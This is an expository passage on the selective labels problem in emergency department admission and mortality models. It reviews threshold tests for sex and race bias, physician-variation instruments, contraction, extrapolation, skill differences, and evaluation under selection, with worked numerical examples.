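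They also compared the model's risk estimates with the acuity scores from triage, using risk-adjusted regression, a method from Jung and colleagues. At the same estimated risk, women's scores were 0.027 points less urgent than men's on the five-point scale. If the risk estimates are right, this gap is the same as if nurses had rated one woman in 37 one level less urgent than they should have.

Sadhuka and colleagues stress that the differences are small and that the model can't explain them. Bias is one possible explanation. Women might also be more likely to arrive when intensive care is nearly full and clinicians are reserving beds for sicker patients. Insurance could also contribute, as could other illnesses that the model leaves out. The crowding explanation is impossible to check properly in this database because, as Johnson and colleagues explain, the curators shifted each patient's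 dates by a different amount. Two patients whose dates overlap may never have been in the department together.

### A simpler check

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, criticize threshold tests for being sensitive to the exact form of the model. They propose a test that uses only admission and death rates. If clinicians admit a smaller share of one group, and the admitted members of that group die more often, then the group faces a higher threshold for admission. If the group admitted less often has the lower death rate among admitted patients, the test is inconclusive.

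The check itself assumes that, as risk rises, the share of patients who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling. This is called the monotone likelihood ratio property, and it tends to hold when risk is about equally hard to judge in both groups. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing, but they did not look at hospitals.

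For intensive care, both comparisons suggest a higher admission threshold for women. Fewer women than men were admitted, and 13.1% of those women died, compared with 12.4% of the men. The evidence is weak, because the mortality gap of 0.7 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4 and could be due to chance.

The joint model finds a higher threshold for admitting women to the ward than for admitting men, but the death rates don't clearly support this. When the published rates for wards and intensive care are combined, about 2.1% of admitted women died, compared with 2.4% of admitted men. Clinicians also admitted fewer women. Together, these differences could mean that the women were at lower risk to begin with. The model's finding therefore depends on its assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution.

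Another reason to trust the ward threshold less is that nobody has checked what the model implies about the discharged patients below it, whereas the hospital recorded deaths both above and below the intensive care threshold. Taken literally, the thresholds mean that no woman who went home had a risk above 0.43% and no man above 0.32%, which allows at most about 830 deaths. The seven-day rates from the Medicare study would give 130 to 270, which is consistent with that limit, but the limit is too loose to be much of a test. The hard cut-off itself is doubtful, since clinicians in the pneumonia follow-up study seem to have sent home a few patients at high risk.

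Studies elsewhere give the intensive care result some support. *Sex differences in the use of mechanical ventilation* cites earlier work in which men entered intensive care more often than equally ill women, though it adds that some neurological diseases may be more common in men. In a nationwide cohort, *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* found that women in intensive care had slightly higher odds of death than men of the same age and severity. This pattern could arise if women had to be sicker than men to be admitted and the severity score did not capture everything clinicians see. It could also arise if the score underestimates how ill women are.

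### Other ways to get different thresholds

The model assumes that clinicians know each patient's true risk. Suppose instead that they send patients to intensive care when they believe the risk is at least 4.5%, but underestimate women's risk by about an eighth. Women would then go to intensive care only when their true risk reached about 5.1%, so they would be treated worse even though clinicians applied the same rule to everyone. The remedy would be to diagnose women better, but an analyst couldn't distinguish this case from a deliberate double standard by looking at the thresholds.

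Inconsistent decisions can also shift the estimates. Pierson and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random from one stop to the next, and the estimated thresholds fell steadily as the variation grew. If clinicians disagree more about men than about women, the model could estimate a lower threshold for men even if the average threshold is the same for both.

Fitting the groups separately can also introduce errors. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) simulated police stops in which drivers' risks were the same by day and by night, but separate threshold tests for day and night estimated different risk distributions. Making the two fits share one distribution detected more of the truly biased precincts, although it estimated the thresholds themselves less accurately. A shared distribution would be hard to justify for women and men, who may really differ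 in risk. Still, the simulation shows that a threshold estimate can shift to compensate for an error in the risk distribution, and the intervals for women and men would not reveal this.

Simoiu and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by replacing race with the day of the week, and then with the season. They found that the thresholds were fairly similar across days and across seasons. A hospital study could run the same check on groups that clinicians have no reason to treat differently. If the intensive care thresholds of two such groups often differed by half a percentage point, the gap between women and men would be very weak evidence that clinicians treat them differently.

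### Clinicians admit patients whom they can help

Clinicians allocate intensive care beds based partly on a patient's risk of death and partly on how much the bed would help. Suppose they send a patient to intensive care whenever it would lower the risk of death by at least two percentage points. For a man at the margin, the risk might be 6.5% on the ward and 4.5% in intensive care. For a woman, it might be 7.1% and 5.1%. Clinicians are applying the same standard of benefit to both, but the hospital records only deaths that occur despite intensive care. A model with a single risk scale could therefore estimate thresholds of 4.5% for men and 5.1% for women, the same as those in Boston.

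The opposite error is also possible. If women benefit more from intensive care than men at the same risk, then even equal thresholds would leave some women without intensive care that would help them.

The model fits patients near the end of life especially poorly. Someone with advanced cancer may choose to die on the ward with good pain relief. In the model, every patient who stays on the ward has a risk below t_ICU, so this patient's risk must be under about 5%. If more women than men make that choice, or if doctors limit treatment for one sex more often, the extra deaths on the ward will raise that sex's estimated threshold for intensive care.

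The fitted effect of age suggests that something like this is happening. For each standard deviation of age, which is about 19 years among admitted patients, the estimated odds of death rise by a surprisingly small 11% for women and 26% for men. A likely explanation is that clinicians send the very old to intensive care less often than their risk alone would suggest, because it would help them less or they don't want it. In the model, staying on the ward implies low risk, so the estimated effect of age shrinks.

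### Age at the front door

Another problem is that the model leaves age out of the emergency department's decision, although clinicians clearly take it into account. Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, linked ages to the visits in the same database and found that clinicians admitted 13% of patients aged 18 to 29 and 61% of those in their eighties. After matching on triage score, vital signs, complaints and diagnoses, the odds of admission were still about four times as high for patients in their eighties.

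In the joint model, all of this becomes part of the unrecorded signal, which must follow a bell curve with the same δ for every patient. Ages in an emergency department are unlikely to fit that shape. If the women who attend include more very young and very old patients than the men do, their risks will be more spread out, and the model may fit some of this difference by moving the thresholds.

A single threshold for each sex could also hide differences between age groups. In the nationwide intensive care cohort, women had higher odds of death overall because of the older patients, while among younger patients men had higher odds. Fitting the Boston model separately within age bands would be an easy improvement. Simoiu and colleagues split drivers by age in this way and found that the gaps between racial groups persisted in every band.

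### Thresholds by race

Sadhuka and colleagues also fitted the model separately to four racial groups. They left out Native American patients because there were too few, and patients recorded as "other" because the category was too vague.

| | Ward threshold | Intensive care threshold | Admitted | Reached intensive care | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.8% (0.6–1.0) | 6.4% (5.5–7.3) | 39.4% | 5.4% | 14.6% |
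| Black | 0.3% (0.3–0.4) | 3.9% (3.6–4.2) | 39.5% | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| White | 0.3% (0.3–0.4) | 4.7% (4.5–4.9) | 53.6% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 0.4% (0.3–0.5) | 3.7% (3.1–4.3) | 36.3% | 3.7% | 8.4% |

The joint model and a more conventional analysis give different results for Black patients. Coggan and colleagues matched Black and White patients on their condition and found that the odds of admission were 26% lower for Black patients. The joint model attributes Black patients' low admission rates to lower risk. It gives the two groups the same ward threshold, and Black patients a lower intensive care threshold.

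Age could explain much of the conflict. Coggan and colleagues do not list it among the variables they matched on when comparing racial groups, and the joint model does not use it until after admission. If the Black patients who come to this hospital are younger than the White patients, the matched comparison will exaggerate the gap in admissions. The simpler check can't resolve the conflict, because Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to be admitted and also less likely to die once admitted. The lower intensive care thresholds do not establish that these groups get preferential treatment.

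The evidence is more consistent for Asian patients. Clinicians admitted them less often than White patients and sent fewer of them to intensive care, and those admitted died more often, both in intensive care and overall. The simpler check therefore agrees with the joint model on both thresholds. However, Asian patients had only about 900 intensive care stays, and the mortality gap in intensive care is only about twice its standard error.

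Language is one possible cause that neither analysis of admission could adjust for. A patient who has trouble describing her symptoms in English may seem less ill than she is, and clinicians may not recognize the danger until her vital signs get worse. Sadhuka and colleagues left language out of their model, and Coggan and colleagues could obtain language data only for admitted patients.

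## Differences between physicians as evidence

Two emergency physicians in the same department may disagree about whether to admit the same patient. A physician who admits more patients lets researchers see outcomes that a colleague's decisions would have hidden.

Suppose one group of physicians admits 300 of every 1,000 patients, and 10 of those admitted die in hospital. Another group sees similar patients but admits 500 of every 1,000, and 12 of those admitted die in hospital. If the second group admits everyone the first would have admitted plus 200 more, the extra 200 account for the two extra deaths, so about 1% of them die. The first group's records contain no outcomes for patients like these.

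The calculation uses the physician on duty as an excluded variable, one that affects admission but is unrelated to the patient's risk. It relies on three assumptions:

- Patients reach physicians more or less at random. This fails if triage staff steer the sickest patients to the most experienced physician, or if some physicians mostly work nights, when different patients arrive.
- Physicians affect the outcome only through admission. This fails if those who admit more also give better treatment in the emergency department.
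- Physicians agree on who is riskier and differ only in where they draw the line. Economists call this monotonicity. Without it, the 500 admitted patients may not include all the kinds of patients among the 300, and the "extra 200" are not a real group.

Physicians differ enough in how often they admit patients to make the idea worth trying. In *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission*, Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues examined 4.6 million visits by Medicare patients to 396 emergency departments. Within a hospital, physicians at the 10th percentile admitted 22.4% of their patients and those at the 90th admitted 47.6%. Physicians who admitted men more often also admitted women more often (correlation 0.99), and the same was true of Black and White patients (0.98). This consistency suggests that some physicians are generally more inclined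 to admit, but it doesn't show that physicians agree about which patients are riskier.

### Two million visits by veterans

*Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) studied 2,098 physicians in 105 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The data covered 2.1 million visits for chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain. The study compared physicians only with colleagues in the same department and adjusted for the time of the visit, the room, the patient's age and sex, and the urgency score from triage.

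The differences for chest pain were large:

| | Physicians at the 10th percentile of admission | Physicians at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 32.6% | 56.6% |
| Admitted patients who left within 24 hours | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Average days in the emergency department or hospital over the next 30 days | 1.54 | 1.96 |
| Laboratory tests per visit | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Coussens and Ly checked whether some physicians had sicker patients by using a score that summarizes each patient's existing illnesses. The score was unrelated to the physician's admission rate, which supports the assumption that patients were assigned to physicians nearly at random. But the score measures how ill patients were before the visit, and two patients with the same history can arrive in very different condition.

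Coussens and Ly could count deaths among patients, including those whom physicians sent home, because the department's combined death records capture about 98% of deaths. Within 30 days, 1.30% of patients with chest pain died, as did 4.25% of those with shortness of breath and 1.70% of those with abdominal pain. Mortality was no lower among the patients of physicians who admitted more. The correlations were all within 0.002 of zero, and the results were similar at 7 days and one year.

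Borderline patients, whom some physicians would admit and others would send home, seem to survive about equally well either way. If so, their two potential outcomes, Y(admit) and Y(discharge), are the same on average. Researchers training mortality models could then use deaths among borderline patients in hospital to estimate deaths among similar patients at home.

The evidence is less precise than two million visits might suggest, because only about a quarter of the chest pain patients would have had a different decision from the other kind of physician. A rough calculation from the published correlation shows that admission could prevent up to about four deaths per 1,000 borderline chest pain patients, or cause one or two. Preventing four would be a substantial benefit, given that only 13 in 1,000 of all the chest pain patients died. (The calculation treats visits as independent, so the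 true range is probably somewhat wider.)

The comparison also cannot be made for very ill patients. Nearly every physician admits a patient in shock, so there is no similar group at home to compare with. The asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data would be missing from the comparison for the same reason, since hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

Coussens and Ly also caution that they did not test whether making physicians admit fewer patients would be safe. A physician under pressure to cut admissions might send home different patients than a colleague who already admits fewer. The results may not apply elsewhere, since about 90% of these patients were men and physicians usually had detailed medical histories for them.

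### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate their contraction method with bail decisions. The method starts with the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and researchers want to know how well a model would do if it released 80.

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
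3. Assume that the model would detain the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as well as the 10 whom the judge detained.
4. Count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear, and divide by 100.
5. Compare this failure rate with that of judges who release 80% of their own defendants.

If judges receive cases at random, the comparison is fair even when judges see things that the data don't record. *The Selective Labels Problem* presents this as a way to compare people with models without estimating what would have happened under a different decision.

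Contraction has limits even in court. It can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%, and its results are noisy if that judge has decided few cases. It also somewhat favors the model, because it assumes the model would have detained all 10 defendants whom the judge detained, when the model might have released some of them. The model's measured performance therefore benefits from whatever the judge noticed about those defendants.

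In an emergency department, admitting a patient reveals the outcome, so the physicians who admit the most patients supply the most labels. Suppose they admit 7,000 of 10,000 patients, and 130 of those admitted die in hospital. To test a model that would admit 5,000, researchers have to choose 2,000 of the admitted patients for the model to send home.

The bail procedure removes the cases with the highest predicted risk and scores the model by how few bad outcomes occur among the rest. Applied unchanged to hospital admissions, it would give the best score to a model that sent dying patients home. Researchers would instead have to remove the 2,000 patients with the lowest predicted risk.

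Suppose 4 of those 2,000 died. The 5,000 patients whom the model would still admit then include 126 deaths. If other physicians admit 5,000 of 10,000 similar patients and 120 of those admitted die, the model appears to identify six more of the patients who will die. The comparison is useful as long as admission does not affect who dies. Both groups of 10,000 would then have the same expected number of deaths, so each additional death among admitted patients would mean one fewer among those sent home.

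But the researchers still don't know how many deaths the model would miss. In court, only released defendants can fail to appear, so counting their failures gives the total, whereas patients can die whether or not they are admitted. The model would miss the 4 deaths among the admitted patients it would send home, plus an unknown number among the 3,000 patients whom the physicians had already sent home. Even the figure of 4 may be too low, because those patients had hospital care and more of them might have died without it.

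### Extrapolating to a physician who admits everyone

If one physician admitted every patient, that physician's records would have no selective labels. Researchers can try to estimate what those records would show by extending the trend across physicians who admit different shares of their patients. The table adds a third group of physicians, who admit 70%, to the two at the start of this section. Its last column assumes that all the physicians agree on which patients are riskier.

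| Patients admitted | In-hospital deaths per 1,000 patients seen | Mortality among the additional patients admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | |
| 50% | 12 | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13 | 0.5% |

A straight line fitted to the three death counts reaches about 15.4 deaths per 1,000 at full admission. But the counts seem to be leveling off, since the first 20-point increase in admissions added two deaths and the second added one. If each further 20 points added half as many deaths as the previous 20, the count at full admission would be about 13.6.

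The two totals are similar, but the estimated risk for the patients sent home, who have no labels, differs fourfold depending on which curve the researcher draws. The physicians who admit 70% record 13 deaths, so the straight line implies 2.4 more among the 300 patients they send home, or 0.8%. The flattening curve implies 0.6 more, or 0.2%.

Monotonicity helps to choose between them. If physicians admit the riskiest patients first, the last 300 should have, on average, no higher risk than the previous 200, whose mortality was 0.5%. The expected number of deaths among the 300 would then be at most 1.5, and the total would be between 13 and 14.5. The straight line gives a total outside this range.

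Without monotonicity, the data constrain the death rate much less. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower bound. Here, the physicians who admit 70% of patients give a lower bound of 13 deaths per 1,000 patients. The upper bound is 313, because the 300 patients they sent home might all have died.

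All these totals estimate the risk of death if admitted. They would match the risk at home only if hospital treatment made no difference, which is more believable for borderline patients than for the sickest.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used extrapolation to train a model on New York City bail cases. They started with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If defendants were randomly assigned to this judge, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate among all defendants. No such judge existed, but some released 85% or more, so the researchers took the trend in misconduct rates among judges with high release rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

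The weights in a linear model depend only on certain averages, such as the average outcome and the average of each input multiplied by the outcome. Arnold and colleagues calculated these averages for each judge's released defendants and extrapolated each one to what it would be if every defendant were released, so they didn't need to fill in an outcome for each detained defendant. A hospital could do the same with, for example, the average of age multiplied by death, to estimate how risk rises with age among all arriving patients.

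Correcting for selection in this way reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5%. This improvement is an estimate, because nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues calculated the error for the whole population from the same extrapolated averages. If the extrapolation was wrong, their measure of accuracy was probably wrong too.

Researchers studying emergency departments would have to extrapolate much further. Among the veterans with chest pain, even physicians at the 90th percentile of admission rates admitted only 56.6%, more than 40 percentage points short of full admission. Over that distance, it matters whether researchers extrapolate deaths per patient seen or, as in the bail study, the rate among those with a known outcome. In the example above, mortality among admitted patients falls from 3.3% to 2.4% to 1.9% as admissions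 rise. A straight line through those rates reaches about 0.7% at full admission, or 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. That is impossible, because the physicians who admit 70% already record 13 deaths per 1,000 patients seen.

Another difficulty is that each physician has few deaths to compare. The veterans' study had about 1,000 visits per physician. If the expected number of deaths for a physician is 13, chance will often make the actual number 9 or 17, a larger difference than the one between the 30% and 70% groups. Researchers would have to pool data from many physicians, and even then they would have no outcomes for the patients whom nobody admits.

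### Heart-attack tests

The veterans' study tested for an average effect of admission, which could be close to zero even if some patients benefit greatly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a similar pattern in heart attack testing.

They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. Physicians had tested patients for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of the visits, using either catheterization or a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to a stent or bypass surgery. They could check its predictions directly only for patients who had a test, so they faced the selective labels problem.

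In the data set aside for evaluation, 266 patients had a positive test. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the untested patients it rated as high-risk would have produced another 2,738 positive tests, an implausible number. The predictions were too high partly because physicians had information that the model lacked. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

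Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients instead of trusting the predictions. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all eligible untested patients. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when this risk is above 2%. The predictions were much too high, but they ranked the untested patients sensibly, which the predictions of Schubert and colleagues' electrocardiogram models did not. One possible reason is that Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model was also trained on adverse events among untested patients.

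Physicians might have had good reasons not to test these patients, such as frailty. The researchers compared shifts to find out whether more testing would have helped. Patients who arrive at different times meet different triage teams, and some teams' patients get more tests. For each patient, they measured the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift, and adjusted for the hour, day of the week, time of year and predicted risk.

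On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better than those who arrived on low-testing shifts. But among patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of tested patients, mortality over the next year was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that physicians test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Telling high-testing staff to test as little as their low-testing colleagues would save money on low-risk patients but harm high-risk ones.

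The estimated benefit seems too large to come from testing alone. By one of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's measures, a patient in the highest-risk group who arrived on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on a high-testing shift and a 16.8% chance on a low-testing one. If that 3-point gap caused the whole fall in mortality, most of the additional tests would have saved a life. By another measure, the shifts differed more, which makes the result more plausible. Even so, staff on high-testing shifts may have helped these patients in other ways, which would violate the assumption that shifts affect outcomes only through testing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue against this by pointing out that the benefit appeared only among patients at high risk of a blockage.

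Coussens and Ly analyzed each complaint separately, but they did not report whether the effect of admission varied with predicted risk. Some of their borderline patients may have benefited from admission while others gained nothing or were harmed. A natural next step would be to repeat the analysis by predicted risk, although this still could not estimate the effect for patients whom no physician admits. The comparison of shifts had the same limitation for patients who would not be tested on any shift.

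### When physicians differ in skill

Under the monotonicity assumption, physicians rank patients in the same order. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, show that this assumption can fail badly. They examined 5.5 million chest X-rays from veterans' emergency departments, where chance largely determined which radiologist read each X-ray and decided whether the patient had pneumonia.

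These labels are selective too, because once a patient starts antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the diagnosis was right. If a radiologist misses pneumonia, the patient usually develops clear symptoms. Chan and colleagues therefore counted a missed case whenever a patient returned within 10 days and a physician then diagnosed pneumonia.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. A standard analysis that used the radiologist as an instrumental variable would therefore imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it.

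Differences in skill explain this. In the model that Chan and colleagues fitted, the average radiologist treats a missed case as nearly seven times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read therefore has good reason to diagnose more patients, but will still miss more cases than a skilled colleague. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

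The same could be true of admission. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 patients will die wherever they are treated. Skilled physicians admit 300 patients, including 12 of those 15. Less skilled physicians admit 500 to be safe, also including 12 of the 15. Both groups therefore send home three patients who die. A researcher who extrapolates from these two groups will draw a flat line at 12 deaths and wrongly conclude that nobody dies at home.

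Differences in skill also make the veterans' mortality result harder to interpret. Suppose admission saves lives, but the physicians who admit most are also the worst at recognizing who needs it. The benefit of their extra admissions could then offset the harm from their mistakes, and mortality would be unrelated to the admission rate even though admission helps borderline patients. Coussens and Ly consider skill a possible explanation for their findings, along with differences in physicians' tolerance of uncertainty and in the level of risk at which they admit, but they could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

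Contraction doesn't require physicians to be equally skilled, because it is meant to show whether a model chooses better than physicians who admit the same number of patients. Arnold and colleagues' method doesn't require decision-makers to agree on who is riskier either. A physician who admitted everyone would record every in-hospital death regardless of skill, so the curve relating recorded deaths to admission rates would end at the right value if the data reached 100% admission. With data that stop at an admission rate of 57%, differences in skill can easily send the extrapolation in the wrong direction.

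A hospital with only inpatient data can make a limited check for differences in skill between physicians. If they all rank patients in the same way, those who admit more should record at least as many deaths per 1,000 patients seen. If they record clearly fewer, that would suggest that the physicians differ in skill, provided that their patients are similar and admission doesn't itself prevent deaths. But the flat line in the example would pass this check. Researchers would need to know who died at home to discover that the less skilled physicians had to admit 200 more patients to catch the same 12 deaths, and that both groups still missed three.

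## Testing a model before and after it is used

Before a hospital uses a mortality model, the model's developers usually test it on a held-out set of past patients whose records they kept out of the training data. The test shows whether the model has merely memorized its training patients. It is weak evidence of how the model will perform at triage, because clinicians admitted every patient in the held-out set too.

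For the 1,000 patients with identical records, a model trained on the admitted patients predicts a 3.7% risk of death. About 3.7% of the held-out admitted patients also die, so the model looks well calibrated, although the true average risk across all 1,000 is 1.45%. Testing the model at a second hospital would repeat the mistake if that hospital also has outcomes only for the patients it admits.

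### Scores that are too low or too high

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) used simulated patients to measure how much selection can distort a model's test score. Each simulation had 10,000 patients with two recorded features, and a model that gave the true risk for every combination of the two. Any gap between the model's score on all patients and its score on those with recorded outcomes therefore came from selection.

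They distinguish three classes of label selection, and their five scenarios cover all three. In selection completely at random, whether an outcome is recorded does not depend on the patient. Selection at random depends only on the recorded features, so outcomes are missing at random in the sense used so far. Selection not at random depends on the outcome itself. The table also shows positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

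| Patients with recorded outcomes | AUROC | PPV | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the truth) | 0.84 | 0.75 | Perfect |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | Perfect |
| Mostly those who are hard to predict | 0.68 | 0.63 | Perfect |
| Mostly those who are easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 | Perfect |
| Everyone without the outcome, half of those with it | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predictions look too high |
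| Everyone with the outcome, half of those without it | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predictions look too low |

Selecting patients by what was in their records distorted the AUROC but not calibration, while selecting them by outcome distorted calibration but not the AUROC. Emergency admission depends on the record and, through what clinicians notice, on the outcome as well, so it can distort both measures.

Weighting recovered the true scores in all five scenarios, but only because Corbin and colleagues knew each patient's chance of selection. In the last two scenarios that chance depended on the outcome, and a hospital can't estimate how admission depends on deaths it never recorded.

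Even in a fairly ordinary emergency department, selection can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and a model flags 1,000 as high-risk. Clinicians admit everyone the model flags and a random third of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000, of whom 100 die | 9,000, of whom 60 die |
| Admitted | 1,000, of whom 100 die | 3,000, of whom 20 die |
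| Sent home | None | 6,000, of whom 40 die |

The model flagged 100 of the 160 patients who died, or 63%, but the hospital's data include only 120 of those deaths, so the figure calculated from them is 83%. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.80 among the admitted patients and 0.77 among all patients. Among the patients sent home it is 0.5, because they all have the same score.

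Counting each unflagged admitted patient three times would correct these figures, because the clinicians admitted a random third of the unflagged patients. Real clinicians try to identify patients in danger. If the 3,000 had included 45 of the 60 unflagged patients who died, the AUROC among admitted patients would have been 0.73, below the true value. A developer who doesn't know how well clinicians spot such patients can't tell whether a test score is too high or too low.

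### Three recent methods

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates how a model will perform on a new population. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares human decisions made with and without an algorithm's advice.

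| Question | Method | Must outcomes be missing at random? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large will a model's error be at another hospital? | *Beyond the Training Distribution* | Yes | One estimate |
| Where is the limit on accuracy and fairness? | *Algorithmic Frontiers* | Yes | One estimate |
| The same, if clinicians use unrecorded information | *Algorithmic Frontiers* | No | A range |
| Do people decide better with advice? | Ben-Michael and colleagues | No, but the advice must be randomized | One estimate |
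| Would the algorithm decide better alone? | Ben-Michael and colleagues | No, but the advice must be randomized | A range |

### Moving a model to another hospital

Hospitals often adopt models that somebody else developed on different patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* combines this problem, known as distribution shift, with selective labels. The method needs a source hospital with outcomes for some of its patients, and a target hospital with records but no outcomes. It gives each labeled patient at the source a weight with two parts:

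weight = (frequency of such patients at the target ÷ frequency at the source) × (1 ÷ chance that the source recorded the outcome).

If patients over 80 are twice as common at the target hospital as at the source hospital, and the source recorded outcomes for half of its patients over 80, each labeled patient over 80 counts four times. The method also predicts the model's error for each patient at the target, then uses the weighted patients to correct the average prediction. It assumes missing-at-random outcomes, overlap, and that patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals. The last assumption fails if one hospital treats them better.

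The tests used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. In the first test, the outcomes were simulated, so the right answer was known. Both the risk and the chance that the outcome was missing rose with age. The model came from a hospital with roughly average patients and was tested at three hospitals whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. The combined method had the smallest bias at all three. A method that corrected only for the difference between hospitals overestimated the model's error, and the overestimate grew as missing outcomes depended more on age. A method that corrected only for selective labels worked where there was no shift but was biased elsewhere. The combined method's advantage in overall error was less consistent. One of the simpler methods roughly matched it at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were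 too uncertain to rank the methods.

The second test used four real laboratory outcomes from the first 12 to 24 hours in intensive care: low blood oxygen and raised levels of troponin I, creatine kinase and BNP, which can all indicate heart trouble or muscle damage. Each outcome was known only if a clinician had ordered the test. For BNP at two hospitals and low oxygen at one, the combined method's estimate of the error was significantly larger than the estimate from the source hospital's own data. Estimates for troponin I and creatine kinase varied less between hospitals.

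Nobody can check these four sets of estimates, because there are no results for tests that weren't ordered. The missing-at-random assumption is also doubtful. A doctor might order a troponin test because the patient complains of chest pain, but the recorded data covered only demographics, details of the admission and the type of unit. In the paper's simulations, every method became biased when a hidden factor affected both testing and the outcome. All of these patients were already in intensive care, so the tests don't cover the decision to admit.

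### Accuracy and fairness

A hospital may want to know whether another algorithm would serve two groups of patients better than the one it uses. *Algorithmic Frontiers* describes an algorithm by its average error in each group and the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three and better on at least one.

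Missing outcomes leave the frontier uncertain, but the paper gives a test of an existing algorithm that requires no knowledge of them. The test applies when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means flagging the same share of each group. It counts the existing algorithm as right about every patient whose outcome is missing, as if everyone it called safe survived and everyone it called high-risk died. No other assumption is more favorable to the algorithm, so if an alternative is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better whatever happened to those patients.

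This test will seldom identify a better algorithm for an emergency department. If clinicians send home more than half of a certain kind of patient, then under the generous assumption, an alternative that classifies these patients differently is wrong about all those with missing outcomes. It is therefore wrong about most of them, even if it's right about the rest. In the Boston data, 52% of all visits lack an in-hospital outcome, and the share must be much higher for patients with reassuring records.

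Accuracy is also a poor measure for mortality prediction because it weights a missed death and a false alarm equally. If 1% of patients die, an algorithm that flags nobody is 99% accurate. The paper has not yet applied its methods to real data.

### Randomizing the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues let a human make every decision and randomize whether that person sees the algorithm's recommendation. They don't need to assume anything about how the human decides, but they do need to assume that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a clinician told a patient about a worrying score and the patient came back sooner as a result.

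Suppose an emergency department tracks deaths at home and randomly splits 20,000 patients into two equal groups. It shows clinicians a model's advice for one group and withholds it for the other.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| Died at home | 10 | 8 |
| Survived at home | 4,990 | 5,192 |
| Admitted, but would have survived at home | Unknown | 202 fewer |

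Apart from chance differences, the two groups contain the same number of patients who would survive if sent home. In the group with the advice, 202 more of these patients went home, so clinicians must have admitted 202 fewer. The department can weigh two fewer deaths and 202 fewer unnecessary admissions against the cost of the model, even though nobody knows the total number of unnecessary admissions in either group.

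With inpatient data alone, the same subtraction works only for the outcome under admission. It would show whether the advice led clinicians to send home fewer patients who would have died even if admitted. This is less useful because admission wouldn't have saved those patients.

The framework also judges each decision only by what would happen without the intervention, so letting a terminally ill patient go home to die would count as a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what would happen with the intervention.

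One experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit cash to be released. A risk score based on age and criminal history recommends for or against cash bail. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. Seeing it increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. It did not significantly change how well the judge's decisions matched who would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

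No part of the experiment let the algorithm decide alone, so its performance can only be bounded. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge required cash bail and the algorithm would not have, because nobody saw how those people would have behaved without it. D'Amour shows that, with one group of human decisions, the range has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × P(human intervenes, algorithm would not),

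where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary intervention relative to a missed bad outcome. When the judge worked without advice, 9.4% of cases were of this kind. With equal costs, the range for the difference in error rates is therefore about 19 percentage points wide. Using both halves of the experiment can narrow it, and D'Amour notes that this gives tighter bounds than comparing the algorithm with the most lenient decision-maker, as contraction does.

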